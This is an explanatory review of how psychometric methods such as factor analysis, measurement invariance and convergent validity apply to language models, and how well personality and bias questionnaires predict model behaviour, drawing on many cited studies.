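Here x stands for a respondent's answers to all the items, and η for their levels on the factors, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Each item has an intercept, τ, which is the expected answer from a respondent whose factor levels are all zero. It also has a loading on each factor, which is the change in the expected answer when that factor rises by one unit. Λ is the table of loadings, and ε is noise and anything else that affects only one item.

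Suppose "I am the life of the party" has an intercept of 3 and loads 0.8 on extraversion and 0 on every other factor. Someone one unit above zero on extraversion should answer 3.8 on average. "I don't talk a lot" might have the same intercept and a loading of −0.8, so the same person should answer 2.2 on average.

The loadings also predict the correlations between items. If two items with a variance of 1 load 0.8 and 0.5 on the same factor and share nothing else, their correlation should be 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. The software searches for the loadings whose predictions come closest to the observed correlations.

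In exploratory factor analysis, every item may load on every factor. The researcher chooses the number of factors and then rotates the solution, which redistributes the loadings to make them easier to interpret without changing the fit. With human answers to a good Big Five questionnaire, the items for each trait, such as extraversion, have large loadings on one factor and small loadings on the other four.

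In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies in advance which items load on which factors by fixing most of the loadings at zero. For example, an extraversion item can load only on extraversion. The model fails if the remaining loadings cannot reproduce the observed correlations.

Two common measures of fit start from a statistic called chi-squared, which grows with the mismatch. If the factor model is correct, chi-squared should on average equal the degrees of freedom, the number of observed variances and covariances minus the number of estimated parameters. Anything above that is excess misfit. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares this excess with that of a baseline model in which all the items are unrelated. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) expresses it per degree of freedom, adjusted for the number of respondents, N:

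CFI = 1 − excess misfit of the factor model / excess misfit of the baseline

RMSEA = √(excess misfit / (degrees of freedom × (N − 1)))

For example, a one-factor model of ten items has 35 degrees of freedom. If fitting it to data from 401 people gives a chi-squared of 85, the excess over the degrees of freedom is 50. If the baseline model's excess is 1,000, the CFI is 1 − 50/1,000, or 0.95, and the RMSEA is √(50/(35 × 400)), or 0.06. The one-factor model would just pass the usual cut-offs of at least 0.95 for the CFI and at most 0.06 for the RMSEA.

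### Four levels of invariance

Measurement invariance means that respondents with the same level of a construct have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls it necessary for valid comparisons between populations.

Researchers usually test measurement invariance in steps. They fit the same factor model to two groups and force more of its parameters to be equal across the groups at each step.

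| Level | What is equal in both groups | What a researcher can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factors | The broad organisation of the answers |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the construct relates to other variables |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the construct |
| Strict | The variances of ε as well | The averages and spread of raw scores |

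Answers on a 5-point scale come in steps, so *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends testing thresholds instead of intercepts. A threshold is the trait level at which a respondent moves from one answer option to the next.

Each new constraint usually worsens the fit a little. Researchers commonly accept a level of invariance if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of water and energy conservation, applies this limit to changes in the CFI, the RMSEA and one other fit index.

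*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) tests invariance between men and women simulated by a language model. The CFI was 0.954 at the configural level, 0.953 at the metric level, 0.932 at the scalar level and 0.931 at the strict level. The drop of 0.021 at the scalar level is about twice what the usual rule allows. The paper acknowledges that the evidence for scalar invariance is limited but still counts its invariance hypothesis as supported. On these figures, a difference in average scores between the simulated men and women would be hard to interpret.

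An invented example shows why. Suppose that a group of people and a group of chatbots both have an average extraversion of 0, and that every item loads 0.8 in both groups. The intercepts are 3.0 for people but 3.5 for chatbots, perhaps because chatbots avoid the lower half of the scale. The average scores are:

people: 3.0 + 0.8 × 0 = 3.0

chatbots: 3.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3.5

A researcher who assumed equal intercepts would conclude that the chatbots were about 0.63 units (0.5/0.8) more extraverted, although the two groups are equally extraverted. Correlations within the chatbot group would not reveal the error, because adding 0.5 to every chatbot's answers does not change those correlations.

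A test of scalar invariance would also miss this case, because when all the loadings are equal, a shift of 0.5 on every item looks the same as a higher trait level. The test detects shifts that differ between items. If only five of ten intercepts were higher, the averages would differ by 0.25 and the constrained model would fit badly, although the fit alone couldn't show which five had shifted. Reverse-keyed items help for the same reason they help separate trait from response bias.

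### Three models from 2023 on the Big Five

Sühr and colleagues looked for the human factor structure in answers from Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They first gave the models a 50-item Big Five questionnaire that more than a million people had answered online. For each respondent, they calculated an "agree bias", the average score on the forward-keyed items minus the average score on the reverse-keyed items after rescoring. This difference is twice the response bias b in Meyer and colleagues' equation.

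Agree bias was close to zero for the average person, 0.6 for GPT-4, and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The last two values were far outside the normal human range. GPT-4's was higher than that of 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

For the factor analyses, the researchers had each model answer the Big Five Inventory-2 as 100 personas, then applied principal component analysis, a close relative of exploratory factor analysis. Human answers to this questionnaire produce five clear blocks, in which forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items load with opposite signs. None of the models produced these blocks, though GPT-4 separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items to a limited extent.

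Confirmatory factor analysis gave the following results when the models could see their earlier answers. The first three numeric columns are averages over the five traits.

| Respondents | Cronbach's alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait | CFI, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
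| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Llama 2 had the highest alpha, 0.94, but the worst one-factor fit. Its RMSEA was 0.65, more than ten times the cut-off. Reporting only alpha would have made these data look excellent, because alpha is high whenever a scale's items correlate well on average. The CFI also depends on whether the correlations follow the pattern a single factor would produce.

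Sühr and colleagues could not go on to test formally whether loadings and intercepts were equal across groups, because the factor model didn't fit any of the language models' data. Forcing two groups to have equal loadings can't improve the fit, so an invariance test only makes sense if the factor model already fits each group separately.

People's answers missed the cut-offs too. With one factor per trait, their CFI was 0.79, almost the same as GPT-4's. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that good fit and invariance are hard to achieve even across human populations, and calls it "both trivial and irrelevant" to use them to judge a model's ability to simulate personality.

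The questionnaire's designers divided each trait into three narrower facets, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion. When Sühr and colleagues allowed for these facets, the human CFI rose from 0.79 to 0.90 and the RMSEA fell from 0.13 to 0.09. The simple model therefore fitted people's answers badly partly because it left out a finer structure that the questionnaire's theory predicts. The same change worsened the fit for both GPT models and raised Llama 2's CFI only to 0.61. When the questionnaire's designers added a factor for the tendency to agree, the human fit became acceptable or nearly so, but the software could not find a solution for this version with any of the language models.

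The fall in the GPT models' fit is odd, though, because a single factor is a special case of three correlated facets. The facet model should fit about as well or better, yet GPT-4's CFI fell from 0.78 to 0.55. Perhaps the analysis did not let the facets correlate, or the estimation went wrong for some traits. Either problem would make the comparison with the human figure, which comes from an earlier study, less fair. One hundred personas is also a small sample for a 60-item questionnaire, which tends to lower the CFI. The missing blocks are therefore better evidence of a different structure than the gap between 0.55 and 0.90.

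### Structure across repeated runs

*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared 365 people in the UK with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The study used no personas and varied the answers by drawing a temperature between 0 and 1 for each run.

The respondents completed two questionnaires. The HEXACO-60 measures six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The 42-item Dark Side of Humanity Scale covers successful psychopathy, grandiose entitlement, sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage.

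GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, so it could not be included in the factor analysis. On the dark-traits scale, the other two models' answers had too little in common across items to justify looking for factors. On the HEXACO-60, the confirmatory analysis of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers produced impossible correlations between factors (above 1), and the analysis for GPT-4 did not converge. The fit to human answers was mediocre, with a CFI of 0.75 and an RMSEA of 0.07.

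In the exploratory analysis, most items in the human data still grouped roughly as the theory predicts. For both GPT models, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, whatever trait they were supposed to measure. Further runs at fixed temperatures also failed to produce a sensible structure.

Peereboom and colleagues then showed what they would have reported without factor analysis. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage, which might have looked like a safety problem. But its honesty-humility scores correlated at about +0.4 with all four dark traits, while the human correlations ranged from −0.33 to −0.57. GPT-4's correlations were negative, at about −0.2, and could easily have been mistaken for evidence of validity. But its answers had no sensible structure either, apart from two small factors, each with a few related items.

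These results are a good reason to distrust the average scores, but they are weaker evidence for Peereboom and colleagues' suggestion that the traits may not exist in language models at all. All the variation came from repeated runs of one model. One person who filled in a questionnaire 400 times would probably not reproduce the human factors either, because those factors describe how people differ from each other. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis assumes a model is like a population.

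### Structure across models

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested 244 models from 49 families, treating each model as one respondent. They first asked whether the items of five Big Five questionnaires suitably describe language models (content validity). The original items did not meet their standard, but items adapted for language models could. They then gave the best questionnaire to all the models.

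Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. How much this matters depends on the source of the other 97%, because noise and model-specific responses to particular items would affect a ranking of the models, while differences between items or traits would not. Still, such a small share is consistent with restriction of range, and it gives users little reason to choose a chatbot by its personality score.

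The factor structure was also wrong, because four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. Any two of these traits therefore shared about 85% or more of their variance, so separate scores for the four would mostly repeat the same information. Comparisons between base models and versions trained as assistants suggested that this training moves scores towards socially desirable traits, which could partly explain why the traits rise and fall together.

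Adapting the items improved their content but did not recover the five factors, so it is hard to blame the whole failure on questions about parties and other things a chatbot doesn't do.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found a similarly broad dimension across 50 models and 45 questionnaires. They reduced each questionnaire to a score on its main factor, then applied principal component analysis to these scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, and 32 of the 45 scores had correlations with it above 0.50 in absolute value.

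To find out what the component meant, the researchers had psychology students rate 300 items without seeing the models' answers. Models that scored high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner experience and less with socially desirable ones. Six rated properties together explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items related to the component. Models from the same company could score very differently. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all the models.

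The 47.1% figure applies only to the questionnaires' main factors, not to every answer, because the summaries left out any further dimensions. It still shows that differences between models have some structure, but that structure doesn't match the questionnaires' labels. A high empathy score, for example, may partly reflect a model's general tendency to claim experiences of any kind.

### Simulated people and real ones

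Researchers who use a language model to stand in for survey respondents need its answers to have the same factor structure as human answers. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, compared 111 Italian university students with two samples of 150 simulated students, using a questionnaire with two items for each Big Five trait. Both simulated samples came from GPT-4 Turbo, already an old model by then. The prompt for one sample described the respondent only as an Italian university student, while the prompt for the other added details such as age, sex, field of study and housing.

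The human answers to an item typically had a standard deviation above 1.2. The simulated answers varied less, especially without the personal details. Both simulated samples also scored higher than the real students on agreeableness, extraversion and openness, but lower on conscientiousness.

Carpi and De Vincenzo then compared the correlations between traits. Five traits form ten pairs, so each sample has ten correlations. The human correlations correlated 0.37 with those from the generic prompt and 0.08 with those from the detailed prompt. With only ten pairs, these figures are very imprecise: a rough 95% confidence interval for 0.37 runs from about −0.3 to 0.8. They therefore can't establish that adding personal details made the correlations less like the human ones. Age and housing are also only weakly related to personality, so there was no strong reason to expect them to reproduce the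 human pattern.

*Plausible but Not Valid* makes a similar comparison for 37 models with Tucker's φ, an index of similarity between two sets of loadings. If all the items load about equally, even a random matching of items gives a high φ, so the researchers shuffled the items many times to see what values chance would produce. On a 17-item scale of work engagement, 10 of the 37 models did no better than chance. They also attempted a formal invariance check but left it out of their scoring because the factor models did not converge reliably on the shorter scales.

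Formal tests do exist for newer models. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave four models (Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus) information about real people and had each model answer Big Five items as those people. They used a network version of factor analysis, in which groups of closely connected items take the place of factors.

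When Gemma simulated people answering one personality inventory, the items formed the expected five groups whatever information the prompt contained, but with Qwen they did so for only one version of the prompt. None of the comparisons with real people reached metric invariance, and more than half the items had significantly different loadings, often stronger for the simulated people.

On a second inventory, all the comparisons reached partial metric invariance, meaning that some loadings matched and others differed, with significant differences for fewer than half of the items. However, the researchers had to remove items to find a common structure, which in one case eliminated the whole agreeableness scale. The human answers to this inventory did not form five clean groups either.

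These results are much better than the missing blocks of 2023, although the methods differ and the newer models had far more information about each person. Detailed, relevant information made the simulated answers more accurate but did not produce full metric invariance. When researchers use simulated people to study how personality relates to something else, the relationship they estimate may therefore partly reflect how the model connects the items.

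### Testing one item at a time

Differential item functioning is a lack of measurement invariance in a single item. An item shows it when people and chatbots with the same overall ability or trait level have different chances of giving a particular answer. A difference in success rates alone doesn't establish it, since one group may be better at the whole test.

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, tested for it with logistic regression:

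log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

R is the respondent's score on the rest of the test, and G is 0 for people and 1 for chatbots. If β₂ differs from zero and β₃ does not, the item is easier or harder for chatbots by the same amount at every ability level, much like a shifted intercept. If β₃ differs from zero, the gap changes with ability, much like a different loading. Suppose β₂ is −1.1 and β₃ is 0. If a student has a 75% chance of answering correctly (odds of 3 to 1), a chatbot with the same score on the rest of the test has about a 50% chance (odds of about 1 to 1).

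One study used a 22-item chemistry test taken by 931 students and a 40-item university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, completed each test 20 times. The logistic method flagged ten items on each test. For example, 92% of students but 48% of chatbot runs correctly answered a chemistry item that required interpreting an incomplete microscopic diagram. On an item about tracking concentrations through several steps, 43% of students and 92% of chatbot runs were correct.

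As a check, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of students 50 times. The logistic method never flagged an entrance exam item, but it repeatedly flagged three chemistry items. All three correlated very weakly with the rest of the test, so the researchers recommend excluding such items. One of the three was also among the ten flagged for the chatbots.

The older Mantel–Haenszel method also flagged all 20 items, but the published tables list each as favouring the opposite group from the one given by logistic regression. Reversed labels are a much more likely explanation than a real disagreement between the methods. The logistic regression labels are consistent with the raw success rates on the chemistry test.

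The 120 chatbot answer sheets come from only six models, so the results are less certain than they would be with 120 independent test-takers. The diagram items also show that a flagged item isn't necessarily bad. If a chatbot knows the chemistry but can't read the diagram, the item is measuring two abilities, and the groups differ on one of them. That is a flaw if the test isn't meant to cover reading diagrams.

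The language of the test may also affect scores. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) reports that models' extraversion scores on one questionnaire were 8.2% higher on average in Russian than in English. Models might really be more extraverted in Russian, so this difference alone does not show that invariance fails. A formal test has to compare an item's shift between languages with the shifts of other items.

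Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ran such a test on questions with correct answers. They gave 102 models translated maths problems in 11 languages, and 103 models translated exam questions in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. They then estimated each question's difficulty in each language, using an equation in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty.

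Because some languages are harder for models overall, the researchers used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages as a common reference, and tested whether the other questions had shifted in difficulty relative to it. On average, 48.3% of the tested maths problems and 31.8% of the tested exam questions differed significantly from their English versions. Swahili had the highest rates, at 63% for maths problems and 69% for exam questions, and Telugu also had a rate of 63% for maths problems. The average shift on the maths problems was 1.14 on the log-odds scale, enough to change a 50% chance of success to 76% or 24%.

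The model rankings were more robust. Dhar and colleagues selected half of the questions using difficulty estimates from one language, then compared models' scores on that half with their scores on the full test, both in another language. For models left out of the difficulty estimates, the median rank correlation was 0.949 for the maths problems and 0.877 for the exam questions. A question can become much harder in Swahili without changing the ranking if it becomes harder for every model. But using a single translated question to compare performance in two languages could be badly misleading.

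Both studies used questions with correct answers. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas* instead tested a questionnaire, a depression scale answered by personas that GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude simulated. Some items worked differently for simulated men and women, but the patterns did not match those in human data, so test developers can't rely on such personas to find items that are unfair to real people. In 2025, Ye and colleagues described tests of item functioning across model families as still at an early stage.

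### What failed invariance implies

Different failures of invariance rule out different comparisons. If the human factor structure is missing, human norms don't apply, and a statement such as "this model is more agreeable than 80% of people" has no clear meaning. If the structure and loadings match but the intercepts don't, a researcher can still study how the trait relates to other variables, but can't compare the two groups' averages. If only a few items fail, a researcher may be able to drop them, which covers less of the construct, or let their parameters differ between groups, which leaves fewer items to link the groups.

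A failed test of factor structure or invariance does not show why it failed. The items may be unsuitable, the prompt may have influenced the answers, or the construct may work differently in language models or not exist in them. Sühr and colleagues conclude that using human personality tests on current models is futile. This is too broad for comparisons between models, because a scale could lack the human factor structure and still measure a stable difference between them. Researchers would need data from many models to show this, and would have to test invariance between model families before comparing their averages.

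Passing tests of measurement invariance would not prove that a model has a personality. A Gaussian copula fitted to human answers can closely reproduce their correlations and averages, so its simulated respondents could pass all four levels of invariance, even though the copula is only a statistical summary of the data. A language model that has learned which answers usually go together could pass in much the same way.

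## Whether scores agree with other tests and with behaviour

To show that a score measures extraversion, researchers also need evidence from outside the questionnaire, either from another kind of test or from the model's behaviour. Scores on one questionnaire often agree closely with scores on another, but they have mostly agreed poorly with behaviour.

### Separating the trait from the method

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between several traits, each measured in several ways. It helps researchers tell whether two scores agree because they measure the same trait or because they come from the same kind of test.

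In the invented example below, several chatbots filled in a questionnaire on extraversion and agreeableness, and human raters scored the same two traits from transcripts of the chatbots' conversations. The diagonal gives each measure's reliability.

| | Extraversion, questionnaire | Agreeableness, questionnaire | Extraversion, transcripts | Agreeableness, transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, questionnaire | 0.85 | | | |
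| Agreeableness, questionnaire | 0.60 | 0.88 | | |
| Extraversion, transcripts | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.70 | |
| Agreeableness, transcripts | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

The convergent correlations, between two measures of the same trait, are 0.35 and 0.40. They are higher, as they should be, than the correlations of 0.15 and 0.10 between different traits measured in different ways. But the questionnaire's extraversion and agreeableness scores correlate 0.60, so a chatbot's extraversion score is more closely related to its agreeableness score than to how extraverted it seems in conversation. Something specific to the questionnaire, such as social desirability, probably affects both scores.

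A researcher who compared this questionnaire only with a second questionnaire would miss the problem, because the same influence would affect both and raise the convergent correlation.

Noise weakens correlations, so the convergent ones look worse than they really are. The correction for attenuation estimates what a correlation would be if both measures were perfectly reliable:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

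For extraversion, this gives 0.35/√(0.85 × 0.70), or 0.45. The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent and that the reliability estimates are correct. It doesn't remove the influence of the measurement method. In this example it also raises the correlation between the two questionnaire scores, from 0.60 to 0.69, so the questionnaire looks no better than before.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* found an average correlation of only 0.09 between models' questionnaire scores and human ratings of their behaviour. The ratings had reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62, which limits their correlation with any questionnaire to between 0.55 and 0.78. The observed correlation is far too low for noisy ratings to explain.

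### The best evidence that tests agree

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) makes the most thorough case that personality tests can work on language models. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in December 2025 covers 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families, including GPT-4o.

Each model took two Big Five inventories, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory, and 11 shorter tests of attributes that correlate with the Big Five in people, such as aggression, creativity and positive emotion. The models answered as 50 fictional people, whose descriptions contain lines like "My favorite holiday is Halloween." The researchers paired each description with every combination of five ways of introducing an item and five versions of the answer scale, which produced 1,250 response profiles.

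Every profile covered all 419 items, so the researchers could correlate scores on one test with scores on another. They presented each item separately, so that the prompt didn't include the model's earlier answers, and recorded the option the model gave the highest probability.

| Model | Average convergent correlation | Average lead over correlations with other traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | −0.24 |
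| Flan-PaLM 62B (instruction-tuned) | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B (instruction-tuned) | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B (instruction-tuned) | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |

For the base models, scores for the same trait on the two inventories were essentially unrelated. For the instruction-tuned models other than Mistral 7B Instruct, they correlated between 0.59 and 0.90. Both groups received the same items and the same fictional people, so the design doesn't automatically produce high correlations.

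The last column applies the logic of the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Serapio-García and colleagues required the convergent correlations to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o met this requirement. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not, because its average convergent correlation was 0.84 and the average absolute correlation between different traits on the two inventories was 0.56, a difference of only 0.28. Even for GPT-4o, the average between different traits was 0.42, although the researchers describe the Big Five as only weakly correlated in people.

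The 11 further tests mostly gave the expected results for the larger instruction-tuned models. Higher agreeableness scores went with lower aggression scores, and higher neuroticism scores with more negative emotion. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated 0.74 with valuing achievement and 0.73 with valuing conformity. The researchers treated these tests as evidence of criterion validity and counted a correlation as a success if it matched or exceeded the one found in people.

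### Why questionnaires can agree without a trait

All 13 tests in this study are questionnaires, and the same model answered them with the same description in its prompt. Their items also overlap in meaning. Both inventories include items about being talkative, and an aggression scale measures something close to the opposite of agreeableness. If a model associates a description with quarrelsome people and interprets the items correctly, it will give that person low agreeableness scores on both inventories and a high aggression score, even if the model has no level of agreeableness of its own.

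The base models' failure doesn't answer the objection, because they are also worse at following an instruction to answer as someone else. The design may also create some of the agreement between tests. The 1,250 profiles describe only 50 people, each in 25 prompt formats, and the researchers used the same 25 formats for every test. If a format with lettered answer options shifts a model's answers, as Schwager and colleagues found for other models, it can shift them on both inventories.

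Results can also depend on which people a model is asked to simulate. In *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questionnaires with two kinds of description of a person. GPT-4's answers had promising psychometric properties when the descriptions were generic, but both models' answers had poor ones when the descriptions used real people's demographic details. Good results with generic descriptions therefore can't establish that a questionnaire works on GPT-4 in general.

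Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, studied how a model infers a person's answers to one questionnaire from their answers to another. They used data from 272 Taiwanese university students who had completed seven questionnaires on subjects including empathy, loneliness, life satisfaction and the Big Five personality traits. For each student, they put the answers to one questionnaire into the prompt and asked the model to answer the other six as that student would, using each questionnaire in turn as the source. They tested 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

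The seven questionnaires have 16 subscales. For each pair of subscales from different questionnaires, Hsu and colleagues compared the correlation a model produced with the real correlation among the students. Larger models reproduced the human pattern better, but they also exaggerated it. The researchers measured this with a regression slope, which is 1 if the model's correlations are as spread out as the human ones. The slope was 0.52 for the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model and 1.53 for the largest. At a slope of 1.53, two correlations that differ by 0.10 among the students differ by about 0.15 for the model.

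Noise in the students' answers could have caused this by weakening the human correlations. Liu and colleagues had earlier reported slopes close to 1 after correcting for this weakening, called attenuation, and suggested that models filter out the noise. Hsu and colleagues applied the correction and still found slopes between 1.19 and 1.39 for models with at least 7 billion parameters.

Much of the exaggeration probably has a simpler cause. Each model was given only one set of answers from each student. If life satisfaction and loneliness correlate −0.5 among people, a forecaster who knows only someone's life satisfaction will produce loneliness forecasts that correlate −1 with it, because the forecasts leave out everything else that makes people lonely. The correction for attenuation removes only noise, so it can't put those other causes back. Serapio-García and colleagues' rule allowed a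 correlation to match or exceed the human one, so the exaggeration would have counted in the models' favour.

Hsu and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. For each subscale, they found the direction in which this activity changes when the prompt describes someone with a high score instead of a low one. They then checked whether subscales that correlate in people have similar directions. In the largest instruction-tuned Qwen model, the similarities between directions correlated 0.66 with the human correlations. Controlling for similarity in item wording lowered this correlation by less than 0.03, which doesn't support the idea that models only match similar words. In the base models, the correlation never exceeded 0.14.

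The larger instruction-tuned models therefore seem to contain information about how human attributes are related, beyond the wording of the questionnaires. Hsu and colleagues did not establish that the models use these directions when they answer. A model could also contain information about how loneliness relates to life satisfaction in people without being lonely itself.

### Personality in generated posts

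Serapio-García and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They pointed out that tests can agree because they share a method, and tried to rule this out with a task that isn't a questionnaire.

They first added personality instructions to the 50 descriptions. The instructions used 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely", to set one trait at a time to one of nine levels. Five traits, nine levels and 50 descriptions made 2,250 profiles. For 11 of the 12 models tested, the questionnaire scores followed the requested level closely, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. Flan-PaLM 540B had the widest range, with its typical score moving 3.67 of a possible 4 points between the lowest and highest levels.

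Four models then wrote social media posts as the same 2,250 personas, and separate software estimated the writer's personality from the text. Questionnaire scores and text-based estimates correlated 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in a human study that the researchers cite.

This is the best reply in the paper. Writing a post and rating a statement are different tasks, and software did the scoring, so a preference for certain answer options can't explain the result. The result is good evidence that a questionnaire can be used to check whether an instructed personality will come through in a model's writing, which would help someone designing a chatbot character.

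The comparison with people is less fair than it looks because the characters ranged from extremely low to extremely high on each trait, and a wider range raises correlations. If everything else stayed the same, the human correlation of 0.38 would rise to 0.67 in a group whose trait levels had 2.2 times the standard deviation.

The adjectives were also in the prompt for both tasks. A model told to be extremely anxious will agree that it worries and will write anxious posts, so the instruction explains both. The experiment doesn't establish that a chatbot's answers without such an instruction predict how it writes or behaves. It also doesn't show that an instructed personality affects behaviour less obviously related to personality than a status update.

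### How well people's answers predict what they do

A test shouldn't be held to a higher standard in language models than it meets in people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that in people, correlations between broad personality traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed about 0.20, while intentions to do a particular thing correlate about 0.47 with doing it.

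In a panel of 16 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.20 would run from about −0.33 to 0.63. Such a panel could therefore show no clear relationship between a trait and a behaviour even if the test worked as well as it does in people. A strong correlation in the wrong direction would be more informative.

### Sexism, racism and moral advice

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* compares models' default answers with their behaviour in realistic user tasks. It includes 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The comparison with behaviour covers only 16 because one model didn't follow the task instructions well enough.

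| Construct | Questionnaire | Task | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Writing reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | Differences in how often gender-stereotyped words appear |
| Racism | Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommending neighbourhoods in ten US cities to Black and white users | Difference in the neighbourhoods' income, employment and similar indicators |
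| Morality | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Advising on 227 moral dilemmas | Share of advice that favours a given moral value |

Scores on the questionnaires correlated in the expected directions. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Respect for authority correlated 0.43 with benevolent sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection. Concern for fairness correlated −0.37 with hostile sexism. On their own, these correlations could be taken as evidence of convergent validity.

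The scores agreed much less well with behaviour. For sexism and racism, the rank correlations between questionnaire and task were weakly to strongly negative, so models that rejected prejudiced statements more firmly tended to behave in a more biased way. For the five moral values, the correlations were negative or weakly positive. The researchers suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

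That explanation is plausible, but the result also depends on how well the tasks measure prejudice. The racism task clearly distinguishes the models. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest, recommended equally prosperous areas to Black and white users, with a difference of 0.01 on the study's index. The difference for the Qwen 2.5 models rose steadily with size:

| Qwen 2.5 model | Advantage for white users |
|---|---|
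| 7B | 0.86 |
| 14B | 1.83 |
| 32B | 2.66 |
| 72B | 3.21 |

A model can only send white users to richer neighbourhoods if it can identify which ones are rich. A very small model may treat everyone alike because its recommendations are close to random. Larger models have probably also learned not to agree with racist statements. Model size could therefore produce a negative correlation between questionnaire scores and biased recommendations, even if racist attitudes have little to do with it. The biased recommendations are harmful either way, and a low questionnaire score would give a false sense of security.

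The sexism measure averages over five word lists, one of which is meant to capture warm, "communal" descriptions of women. The published list contains "her" and "him" but not "his". Because "her" is the feminine form of both "him" and "his", a letter about a woman will score as more communal than an otherwise identical letter about a man.

Noise is a smaller problem. The models' average sexism scores have a standard deviation of about 0.09, and a single model's score varies by about 0.08 between runs. The study averaged five runs, which gives a reliability of roughly 0.83.

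For the moral dilemmas, GPT-4o judged which action a model's advice favoured. Its judgments matched human ones in 88 of the 100 cases that the researchers checked, which is good enough for a rough comparison. However, the models gave quite similar advice. The share that favoured fairness, for example, ranged only from 59% to 71%. This narrow range would weaken any correlation with the questionnaire.

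### Ratings compared with likely replies

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities the models assign to different replies to everyday requests. They tested eight open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. Each model completed two questionnaires on ten basic values and two on the Big Five personality traits, one long and one short in each case.

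The replies came from an existing dataset of 104 real requests for advice or conversation, each with five possible replies. An earlier study had asked 681 people how similar each reply was to their own thinking. If people who valued security identified with a reply, for example, the researchers tagged it with security. Song and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would produce each reply and averaged the logarithms of these probabilities for each value or trait. This gave every model a second profile, which they compared with its questionnaire profile by rank correlation.

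| Profiles compared | Ten values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Replies and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Replies and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

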